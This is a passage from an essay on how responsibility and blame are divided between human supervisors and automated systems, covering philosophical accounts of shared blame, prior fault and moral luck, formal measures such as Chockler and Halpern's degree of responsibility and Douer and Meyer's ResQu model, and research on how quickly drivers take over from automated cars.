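Flemisch's team divide responsibility between the driver's side and the car's side as if it were a fixed total. In *Sharing Responsibility* (1985), Michael Zimmerman denied that each person's responsibility shrinks merely because other people are responsible too. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the idea of a fixed total the "pie fallacy", since it treats responsibility as a pie in which a bigger slice for one person leaves less for everyone else. On his account, how responsible people are depends on their own connection to the outcome, including how much their action contributed, how freely they acted, and what they could have foreseen.

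Suppose an employer allows either of two managers to veto an applicant, and both veto the same applicant out of prejudice, without knowing what the other has done. Either veto would have been enough to reject the applicant. Each manager is fully to blame, and the other's prejudice doesn't reduce that blame, so their shares would total 200 percent if blame were measured in percentages.

Now suppose that a rejection requires two vetoes. Zimmerman would still hold each manager fully responsible. Kaiserman would say that each is less responsible for the rejection, because each veto only contributed to it. This reduction would be just as large if the second veto had come from a computer glitch, since it doesn't depend on the other manager's guilt.

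*Degrees of Causation* (Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, 2009) makes a case for measurable shares of causation. It treats a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for the outcome, and defines degrees of contribution on that basis. Such measures can account for the common judgement that a shareholder with 40% of the votes did more to pass a motion than one with 2%. They do not require blame to have a fixed total, because a small contributor may have acted out of malice and a large one by honest mistake.

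Compensation, however, usually has a fixed total. If a crash costs a pedestrian £100,000 and the driver pays £30,000, someone else must pay the other £70,000 or the pedestrian bears the loss. Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, notes a widespread view that the fairness of both punishment and compensation varies with responsibility. Even so, one person's payment reduces what the victim still needs, whereas punishing one person doesn't reduce the punishment another deserves. The percentages used to divide compensation in a lawsuit are therefore a poor guide to how much blame each side deserves.

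Reducing the driver's blame does not by itself increase the maker's. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues assign the responsibility a driver loses to engineers and managers. This makes sense for duties, since somebody has to watch for hazards, and for the cost of compensation, but not for blame. Having only one second to react is a good reason to excuse a driver, but it has little bearing on the maker's blame, which depends on what its staff knew, what they could have changed and how carefully they tested the car. Everyone involved might be blameless, which would be a responsibility gap, or the driver and the maker might both be fully to blame.

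By the same reasoning, a maker doesn't escape blame just because a human driver came between its software and the crash. Kaiserman imagines a bomber whose fuse goes out before a passer-by relights it. The bomber seems less responsible for the resulting death than if the fuse had kept burning, but the same would be true if lightning had relit it, so it makes no difference that the second cause was a person. He argues that responsibility depends on whether the later event was normal in the circumstances. By that standard, a maker could argue that it was less to blame if the driver had deliberately disabled the alarm. Its argument would be weaker if the driver's attention had merely drifted after an hour of watching the car drive itself, as most people's would.

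### Prior fault

A driver who is reading when the alarm sounds may have no chance of reacting in time. Most people would still blame the driver, who chose to read while responsible for supervising the car. This is prior fault, meaning blame for an earlier choice that left a person unable to act later. The same reasoning, which philosophers call "tracing", applies to the drunk driver.

Prior fault is consistent with the proportionality principle, but it changes when to measure control. The driver had almost no control when the alarm sounded but a great deal when picking up the book. Coates and Swenson reason similarly about a racist whose repeated hateful thoughts have dulled his ability to see why he should respect other people. They argue that his insensitivity does not substantially reduce his responsibility because it is largely his own doing. They compare him to someone who tries to escape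 an obligation by tying himself to a chair. Brink and Nelkin note that the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, similarly allows a defence of duress only to people who were not responsible for being under duress.

A recruiter who never opens a rejected application lacks knowledge more than control. She has days to look and permission to do so, but she does not know that the software has rejected good applicants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposal is that ignorance does not excuse people when it results from a blameworthy failure to improve their knowledge. If checking a sample was part of the recruiter's job and would have revealed the errors, her ignorance is no defense. But if the files contained only scores with no explanation, opening them might have taught her nothing, and her omission would matter much less.

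Gideon Rosen, Michael Zimmerman and Neil Levy have argued for a stricter condition, that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did while knowing it was wrong, which Rosen calls "a knowing sin". The driver who reads despite knowing the rules meets this condition. A recruiter who has never considered that the software might be wrong does not, and neither does a driver whose mind slowly wanders. Many people will find the condition too strict because it would excuse much ordinary carelessness, but it does distinguish drivers who choose a distraction from those who merely fail to stay alert during a dull task.

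In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas objects that people often cannot foresee the later harm when they make the earlier choice. He describes Jeff, who as a teenager decides to become a jerk because the jerks at his school are popular. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off his staff cruelly. By then his cruelty comes naturally, but he still seems blameworthy for it, even though he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs as a teenager.

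John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that the person need not have foreseen the particular harm. Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, and the layoffs are an example of this. Likewise, the driver who opens a book cannot foresee which lorry will stop or when, but can easily foresee reacting late and crashing.

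The reply needs a limit, because nearly every harm is foreseeable under a description as vague as "something might go wrong". Feinberg's condition for fault is a reasonable limit. It requires the harm to be of the sort that the earlier act made likely. A crash is the sort of harm that makes reading at the wheel wrong. Cases are harder when more time passes between the act and the harm. Suppose the recruiter skipped a training session on automated scoring two years ago, before her employer bought the software. If nobody had told her what the session was about, she could not have foreseen that missing it would lead to unfair rejections. A defender of tracing can accept that skipping the session does not make her blameworthy for the rejections, and look for a later choice that might, such as ignoring complaints from applicants.

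### Responsibility without control

Some philosophers deny that blame requires control. In *Involuntary Sins* (1985), Robert Adams argues that people can deserve blame for states of mind they did not choose, such as ingratitude or contempt. Angela Smith begins *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005) with the example of forgetting a close friend's birthday. She did not decide to forget, but the friend might reasonably feel hurt, because people tend to remember what matters to them. On this approach, called attributionism, people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements and values, even if they had no control over it.

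This argument is somewhat persuasive in hiring. A recruiter might approve a shortlist without noticing that it contains nobody over fifty, because it never occurs to her that older people are worth hiring. She did not choose to overlook them, but the oversight reflects badly on her.

A defender of the principle can reply that a bad attitude justifies criticizing someone's character, but that holding them accountable requires more. The philosopher Gary Watson draws this distinction because accountability exposes people to demands and penalties, which raise questions of fairness. Attributionists answer that a person who meets the conditions for criticism can also be held accountable. Hieronymi (2020), in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation*, notes that people often assume a penalty is fair only if the person had an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but seldom explain why.

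One possible explanation is that people need to be able to plan their lives so that penalties do not fall on them at random. This clearly applies to prosecution, dismissal and public shaming, which an operator may face after a failure. Private resentment fits the explanation less clearly, because it may simply be a response to what someone's conduct reveals about them. The first premise of the argument is therefore better supported for penalties than for resentment.

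Attributionism also gives little support for blaming an operator in a moral crumple zone. A driver who needs two seconds to react but has only one reveals nothing about their values by crashing. Attributionists and defenders of fair opportunity would both excuse that driver, though for different reasons. They disagree mainly about people who had little control and did not care.

### Moral luck

A different challenge comes from cases in which blame seems to depend on luck. The philosopher Hartman describes two equally reckless drivers who both swerve and hit a kerb. One kills a pedestrian standing there, while the other hits nobody because nobody is there. If the first driver deserves more blame, the extra blame is due to something neither driver controlled.

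People accept the Control Principle, that moral assessment should depend only on what is within a person's control, but regularly judge others in ways that break it. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel made this problem famous in 1976. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, applying the principle consistently seems to make it impossible to assess anyone for anything. Nagel reasoned that luck affects the results of people's actions, the situations they face, and even their temperament, so there may be nothing left to blame them for once luck is set aside.

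If Nagel is right, scaling blame to control would bring everyone's blame close to zero. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* answers that he assumes responsibility requires total control. A fair opportunity requires only the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons, and the proportionality principle needs no more control than that. Most drivers, for example, can choose to put a phone away, even though they do not choose their reflexes or the weather.

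The two reckless drivers need a different answer. Michael Zimmerman has argued that someone who succeeds in killing is responsible for more things than someone who tries and fails, but not to a greater degree. On this view, one driver is to blame for recklessness and a death, and the other only for recklessness, but both deserve the same amount of blame. Many people will find this hard to accept when one family has lost someone. Part of their reaction may concern compensation, which does depend on the result, since only one driver has caused a loss that somebody must compensate for.

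Williams was less inclined to defend the connection between morality and control. Crisp, in *Moral Luck and Equality of Moral Opportunity*, quotes his remark that "the idea of the voluntary is essentially superficial". His best-known example is a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not. Adams (2014), in *No Fault Responsibility For Outcomes*, goes further and argues that people can be responsible for a bad outcome without being at fault. A defender of the proportionality principle can accept both points. The driver of an automated car that kills someone may rightly feel terrible, visit the family and help investigators, but this does not imply that other people may blame the driver.

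Luck also affects how much control people get. Suppose two drivers are reading in identical cars, and one gets ten seconds' warning of a stopped lorry while the other gets one. Both crash. If we judge them only by what they could do after the warning, the second driver deserves less blame purely by chance. Taking their earlier fault into account removes most of that difference, because both chose to read when they had full control and could have foreseen that a warning might come late. If neither had been reading, the difference would remain, because the first driver would have missed a fair opportunity to stop and the second would have had none.

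## Measuring one person's share of an outcome

Matching a person's responsibility to their control requires estimating how much influence they had. Computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas for this. Most measure causal responsibility, not blame, and they can give very different numbers for the same person.

### How close an act came to being decisive

A common test for whether an act caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. The test fails when more people act than the outcome requires. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, removing any one vote would not have changed the result, so by this test nobody's vote caused the victory.

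Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), ask instead how much else would have to change before a particular act became decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

N is the smallest number of changes needed before one person's vote could change the result. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, making the count 6–5. N is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), or 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, N would be 0, and each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1. After a 1001–0 win, each voter's degree is 1/501. People who voted for the loser did not cause the victory, so their degree is 0.

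These degrees need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the unanimous election and 6 in the close one.

The formula can still give surprising results. Suppose again that either of two managers can veto an applicant and both do. Each manager's veto would become decisive after one change, removing the other veto, so each has a degree of 1/2. If rejection instead requires both vetoes, each is already decisive, so each manager has a degree of 1. The degree is higher in the second case because the formula measures how much the rejection depended on each veto, not how much each veto could achieve by itself. Kaiserman would rank the two cases the other way round.

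The formula can also overstate a supervisor's responsibility. Suppose a car crashes because neither its software nor its driver brakes, and braking by either would have prevented the crash. Both failures were decisive, so the driver's degree of responsibility is 1. It is 1 even if nobody could have reacted that quickly, unless whoever sets up the calculation rules out braking in time.

Such modelling choices can greatly change a person's degree of responsibility. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, the single vote would then have decided the election, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If all 1,000 votes must go to one candidate, the single vote can never change the result, and the degree is 0.

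Chockler and Halpern add a measure called the degree of blame to account for what people know. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility a person would have in each situation they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. For example, suppose a firing squad has ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

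Despite its name, this measure does not fully capture moral blame, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They accept that moral questions seem to require both.

### The part the software leaves open

The 1/(N + 1) formula applies to one past event whose details are known. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Douer and Meyer, industrial engineers at Tel Aviv University, argue that designers instead need the human's average contribution over many future events that nobody can predict exactly. A journal published the final version of their model in 2020.

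The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Entropy is 0 when a result is certain and highest when all the possible results are equally likely. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time is easier to predict, and its entropy is only about 0.47 bits. To calculate the entropy of Z, multiply the probability of each possible result by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add up the products and reverse the sign:

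H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

In the ResQu model, Z is the action finally taken and Y is the automation's output. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who already knows the output. The human's share of causal responsibility is the fraction of the original uncertainty that remains:

human share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

The person's share is 0 if the automation's output completely determines the action, and 1 if knowing the output does not help predict the action at all.

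Suppose hiring software recommends half of the applicants for an interview. The recruiter follows it 90% of the time, whether it recommends an interview or a rejection.

1. The recruiter interviews half of the applicants overall, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Without the recommendation, the decision is as hard to predict as a fair coin, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
2. With the recommendation, the decision is as predictable as the bent coin, so H(Z|Y) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits.
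3. The recruiter's share is 0.47 / 1 = 0.47.

If the recruiter follows the software 99% of the time, the share drops to 0.08. Overruling one in ten recommendations gives a share of almost 0.5, so the share differs from the percentage of recommendations the recruiter overrules.

The formula also has a serious flaw, because it measures how unpredictable the human makes the result, not whether the human improves it. Suppose the software is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants, 50 in each half. The table compares five recruiters.

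| What the recruiter does | Recruiter's share | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Overrules the software on exactly the 100 applicants it got wrong | 0.47 | 0 |
| Overrules it on 50 applicants in each half, picked at random | 0.47 | About 180 |
| Tosses a coin for every applicant | 1 | About 500 |
| Approves every recommendation | 0 | 100 |
| Reverses every recommendation | 0 | 900 |

The recruiter who picks at random corrects about 10 errors and reverses about 90 good decisions, yet has the same share as the one who corrects every error. The recruiter who reverses everything does the most damage but has a share of 0, because the software's output still predicts each decision perfectly.

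This flaw matters less when the model predicts what people *should* do. For those calculations, Douer and Meyer assume a rational person who knows how good the automation is, has some separate information, and departs from the automation only when that information justifies it. The human's share then depends mainly on how well the human tells cases apart, such as good applicants from bad ones, compared with the automation. The standard measure of this skill is sensitivity. In their example of a weapon that identifies targets, the human's share falls below 20% when the automation's sensitivity is more than double the human's. When their sensitivities are equal, the share is about 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because the human has little reason to defer to poor automation.

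Douer and Meyer also find that formal authority can make surprisingly little difference to a person's share of an outcome. They compare a weapon that fires only if a human approves with one that fires unless a human stops it. If the human has the same information and makes the same choices in both cases, the human's share is the same.

However, the model leaves out time, including how long a decision takes, and treats the abilities of the human and the machine as fixed. It therefore suits a recruiter who handles hundreds of similar applications better than a driver who has one second to respond to a hazard.

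Comparing a person's actual share with the share a rational person would have can also be useful. An actual share far below the rational one suggests neglect, as with the driver who looked at a phone, while one far above it suggests that the person interferes too much.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the first, 60 students played factory quality inspectors. They saw each item as a rectangle and had to accept intact items, which were usually shorter, and reject defective ones, which were usually taller. The heights of intact and defective items overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified each item.

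The researchers made the task easy for half of the students and hard for the other half by changing how much the heights overlapped. Each student worked with a weak system, which was right about 69% of the time, and a strong one, which was right about 87% of the time. They judged 100 items with each, and the first 50 were mainly for practice. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective item. Afterwards they rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much they had contributed.

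| Student's version | System | Share predicted for a rational person | Measured share | Student's own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students relied more on the strong system, as the model predicted, and felt less responsible when they did. But those with the hard version and the strong system relied on it much less than they should have, and their share of responsibility was almost four times what the model predicted. The combined sensitivity of student and system was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have done better by just following the light. This illustrates the flaw in the formula, since a higher share of responsibility came with worse decisions.

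The second experiment gave 30 students the hard version and two strong systems. One system weighed the two kinds of error the same way the students' scoring did. The other put so much weight on catching defects that it also flagged 65% of the intact items. The model predicts that people should take much more responsibility when a system weighs errors differently than they do, even if it is better than they are at telling the items apart. The students did take more responsibility with the overcautious system, where their measured share was 85% (predicted 73%), than with the other, where it was 43% (predicted 12%).

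Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 with the predicted shares and 0.94 with the students' own ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. These correlations are limited evidence of close agreement, because each rests on only six group averages, and a high correlation shows that two numbers rise together, not that they are equal. The model predicted well which groups would take more responsibility, but not how much the weaker students would take with a strong system.

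People also have to judge the responsibility of others, as managers and investigators do. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, repeated the task with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student (the actor) did the hard version while the other watched from behind. The actors' measured shares were 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, close to the earlier results.

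Both groups rated the actor as less responsible with the strong system than with the weak one, but the observers' average rating fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1, compared with 4.5 to 2.5 for the actors. The observers adjusted too little for the quality of the system, though they did not rate the actors as more responsible overall. This small adjustment works against an operator who is right to rely on a good system.

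### A false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk containers, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the container is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator responds to the false alert by pressing the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

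These false alerts are so rare that 99.975% of alerts are correct. Operators estimated that about 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Flushing a container that still has milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels. Leaving the control room to check a container that turns out to be empty delays production by 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks the container still has milk. The alert is so much more reliable than the operator's memory that the container is still 99.775% likely to be empty. The expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels for checking (0.99775 × 750) and about 11 shekels for flushing (0.00225 × 5,040). An operator who wants to keep costs down should always flush. The alert then completely determines the action, and the operator's share of causal responsibility is zero.

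Staff at the factory judged responsibility differently. The researchers described three incidents to a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer, and asked how responsible the operator in each incident was.

In one incident, a worker believed a false alert on a busy morning and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, a loss of 10,000 shekels. The operator who answered the questionnaire thought the worker had little responsibility, because following such a reliable alert was normal and logical. The supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the other three respondents gave similar ratings. When the loss was only 2,000 shekels and the container had been due to run out, the supervisor and the two managers assigned only partial responsibility. In the last incident, the worker doubted a correct alert and went to check, which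 cost 750 shekels. Most of the staff approved of the check, but three still held the worker responsible for the delay.

Douer and colleagues compare these judgments to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. They call the answers anecdotal because only five people gave them.

In the worst incident, the shift manager had filled the container only half an hour earlier, and a full container usually lasts four hours. The supervisor may therefore have had a point in saying that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation compares only flushing the container with walking over to inspect it, and a phone call would have been far easier than the walk. The zero is also an average over all alerts, most of which arrive when the container is empty. It therefore does not show that the operator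 had no good way to prevent this loss.

### Beliefs and the cost of acting differently

The dairy operator's defence depends on what else the operator could have done and how much trouble it would have been. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include both in a formula. They first compare how likely the harm was, given what the person did, with how likely it would have been if the person had done something else:

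δ = P(harm if the person does what they did) − P(harm if they take the alternative)

If the alternative would have made the harm more likely, δ counts as 0. They then reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the person more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (W − extra cost) / W

The cost can be effort, time, distress or danger. W must be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger W is, the less the cost reduces blame. The person's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result across all the alternatives.

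To take an invented example, suppose a recruiter approves the software's list without watching any of the rejected interviews, and this gives one capable applicant a 30% chance of being unfairly rejected. Watching a sample would lower the chance to 10% but take two extra hours. δ is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If W is 10 hours, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.2 × (10 − 2) / 10 = 0.16. If watching the sample took eight extra hours, the degree would be 0.04.

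The formula also quantifies the graded view of the three drivers who had one, four and ten seconds to react. Suppose that drivers who ignore the alarm always crash, and that those who respond at once crash 100%, 30% and 2% of the time respectively. If responding has no drawbacks, the degrees of blameworthiness for ignoring the alarm are 0, 0.7 and 0.98. Having more than ten seconds could raise the degree by at most 0.02, because it cannot exceed 1.

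The probabilities come from somebody's beliefs, and the choice of whose beliefs to use can decide the case. A recruiter who is certain that the software never makes mistakes sees no benefit in checking it, so by her own beliefs δ is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not think people should escape blame this way. They describe a doctor who is too lazy to read a warning about a drug and prescribes it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. They would use the probabilities the doctor should have had after reading the warning. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone still has to decide what a recruiter ought to know about the software.

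The degree of blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time, not to the act as a whole. Under this formula, someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people and kills one is fully blameworthy for that death, even though many people would think the choice was right. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately for this reason.

One person's share is also hard to measure when a group causes the outcome. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, so many fishermen overfish that the stocks collapse. Each correctly believes that the others will overfish whatever he does, so his restraint would make almost no difference and his degree of blameworthiness is low. But the group could easily have prevented the collapse, and its degree of blameworthiness is close to 1. Employers can create the same pattern by spreading the review of a flawed system among many recruiters, none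 of whom could have fixed it alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the 1/(N + 1) approach might help divide the group's blame among its members, but they leave the details to further research.

### Room to move in traffic

Road users influence one another even when they do nothing, because a stationary car can block a lane. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, therefore measure how much one road user limits the safe moves available to another. They count the moves that would not cause a collision and compare the number with what it would have been if the first road user had made a prescribed default move:

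reduction = (safe moves under the default − safe moves in fact) / safe moves under the default

The researchers test the metric in a simulated grid where each car can stay still or move up to four cells in any of four directions. In one case, two cars are in a single lane and the default is to stay still. If car 1 stays still, car 2 has six safe moves. If car 1 moves one cell towards car 2, five remain, so the reduction is (6 − 5) / 6, or about 0.17. If car 1 moves one cell away, car 2 has seven safe moves and the result is about −0.17, which they call courteous. A result of 1 means car 1 has left car 2 with no safe move, and they would hold car 1 completely responsible for car 2's situation.

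The choice of default move builds a norm into the calculation. On a road where cars should keep moving, the default might be to advance one cell. Car 1's move towards car 2 would then score 0 instead of 0.17, because by definition a car that makes its default move has no responsibility for the other car's situation. The method also assumes that everyone knows the defaults and has perfect information. It treats each car as a single agent, so it can compare two cars but cannot divide responsibility between a driver and the company that wrote the software.

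Two later works extend the metric. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), also from Delft, replaces the grid with continuous movement. It applies the metric both to past events and to decisions not yet made, so that an automated vehicle could account for its effect on others before it moves.

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) fix a problem much like the one in the 11–0 election in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*. If two road users each block the same moves, removing only one of them leaves those moves blocked, so the original metric gives both a score of 0. The new version also calculates what would happen if a whole group had made its default moves. In one simulation, a robot cuts across the paths of seven pedestrians. It limits three of them by itself and the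 other four only in combination with another pedestrian, so the original metric misses its effect on those four.

The researchers then rank the members of a group in tiers. Members who limit someone's moves on their own, or jointly with others who have no effect on their own, rank above those whose influence depends on what members of higher tiers do. A ranking can show who contributed to a crash, but not how much of the responsibility each person should bear.

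### Several scores for one recruiter

The formulas answer different questions, as the table shows.

| Measure | What it compares | Event or average | Causation or blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | What happened and the nearest situation in which the act would be decisive | One event | Causation |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame | Degrees of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible | One act, averaged over beliefs | Causation, adjusted for knowledge |
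| Douer and Meyer's ResQu share | How predictable the action is with and without the automation's output | Average over many events | Causation |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness | The chance of harm from the act and from the alternatives, allowing for cost | One act, using probabilities | Blame |
| George and colleagues' action-space reduction | Another road user's safe moves in fact and under a default | One moment | Causation |

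Suppose a recruiter who follows the software's recommendations 99% of the time approves the unfair rejection in the earlier example. Her degree of responsibility for the rejection is 1, because she could have prevented it by changing only her own decision. Her ResQu share is 0.08, because the software's recommendations almost always determine her decisions. Her degree of blameworthiness for not watching the sample is 0.16. Both the 1 and the 0.08 are calculated correctly, so in a dispute the employer could cite the first and the recruiter the second.

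More data would not settle which number to use, because several of the inputs are judgments about fairness. Somebody has to decide which alternatives count, what the recruiter should have known about the software, how much inconvenience excuses her, and which moves are the default on a road. When a person was at fault earlier, they also have to decide which act to assess, because a driver's degree of blameworthiness may be 0 for failing to brake in the last second but high for opening a book beforehand.

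## What drivers can do when automation fails, and how they are blamed

To fairly judge a driver who missed a hazard, we need to know how long a person takes to go from supervising a car to driving it. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* lists the steps a driver must complete before steering or braking: perceiving the warning, processing it, working out what is happening on the road (called gaining situation awareness), deciding what to do, and putting hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals.

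### From the alarm to the first action

The steps overlap, so researchers usually time them together. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters typically register that input once the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10% of its range. Getting hands and feet back into position takes about the same time in different situations, perhaps because it is partly a reflex. Most of the variation in takeover time therefore seems to come from understanding the scene and deciding what to do.

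Drivers can take those steps very quickly when the need to act is obvious. In the simulator experiment in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the automation malfunctioned and the car crossed the centre line. On average, the 31 drivers first moved their hands to steer 0.37 seconds later.

An analysis of 520 takeover cases, which Liang and colleagues cite, found that drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond to a takeover request, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Traffic and distraction both affect response time. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. In another, which was less urgent, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds and older ones 4.33. A minority of drivers need much longer than the average, so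 a warning designed around the average will come too late for them.

At 100 km/h, a car covers about 28 metres every second.

| Interval | Seconds | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| From crossing the centre line to the first hand movement | 0.37 | 10 m |
| Average takeover time across studies | 2.72 | 76 m |
| A common warning time in experiments | 7 | 194 m |
| Slowest average in any one study | 19.79 | 550 m |

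After the driver's first input, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs another 55 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver with an average takeover time would therefore need about 131 metres, or 4.7 seconds of warning, to stop behind a stationary lorry.

This changes our view of the three drivers who had one, four and ten seconds' warning. At 100 km/h, the driver with four seconds would still hit the lorry at about 60 km/h after responding in the average time and braking hard, unless there was room to steer around it. At 50 km/h, the same response would stop the car with about four metres to spare. The driver with ten seconds could wait about eight seconds before braking and still stop in time, even at 100 km/h.

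Drivers may respond quickly to a takeover warning but need more time to respond safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes research in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Other researchers found that situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), drivers with six seconds to take over detected 49% of the hazards, while those with three detected 29%. Even after taking the wheel, according to *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, drivers pass through a stage without control and a stage in which they overshoot before their steering becomes stable.

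Experimenters often give drivers seven seconds' warning, but some found that drivers still understood the situation poorly. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these recommendations leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver's first input, more than twice the takeover time. They propose that cars predict how long the particular driver will need and add a buffer. However, drivers may take very early warnings for false alarms, and the car must detect the problem early enough to give them. To give ten seconds' warning at 100 km/h, it must detect the problem 278 metres ahead.

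### When no alarm sounds

When automation fails silently, the driver must notice the problem unaided, and there may be little to see. A car that has failed to recognise a stopped lorry keeps driving as it did before. The drivers who reacted in 0.37 seconds had a much clearer cue because their car was crossing the centre line. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes another study in which the automation switched off without warning and 75% of participants could not keep the car from leaving its lane.

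Drivers on real roads often intervene without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. They studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, excluding those in which the driver simply wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light. Among the takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6% began while the automation was still on, though typically less than a tenth of a second before it switched off.

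Taking over did not immediately make the situation safer. Wang and Zhou measured time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than it had in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

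The reason is partly mechanical. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. By Wang and Zhou's formula, it starts to rise only when the car is slowing, relative to the one ahead, by more than the closing speed squared divided by the gap:

10² / 30 = 3.3 metres per second squared

When a driver brakes more gently, the time to collision keeps falling at first, even though the driver is responding to the danger. An investigator who looks only at the moment the driver took control would overestimate how much that control improved safety.

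Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases and found that the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 43% of them. In about 30% of those rapid approaches, a vehicle visible on the video was missing from the car's recorded signals, appeared in them late, or did not match them. This looks like silent failure, although the component at fault cannot be identified from the recordings. The data probably overstate drivers' ability, because they exclude drivers who never noticed the problem and so never took over.

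### Losing vigilance

Automation also makes drivers less ready to take over when it fails. When the car steers and brakes, the driver has little to do except wait for a failure that seldom comes, and attention drifts. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as "ironies of automation". A reliable machine leaves its operator less practised and less watchful, but the operator must still handle the cases the machine cannot.

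Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, looked for these effects in 99 of 103 interviews with Tesla users. Many of the drivers trusted Autopilot, the more familiar of the two systems they used, on motorways. The other system, Full Self-Driving Beta, also made turns and drove on city streets, and Tesla warned users that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

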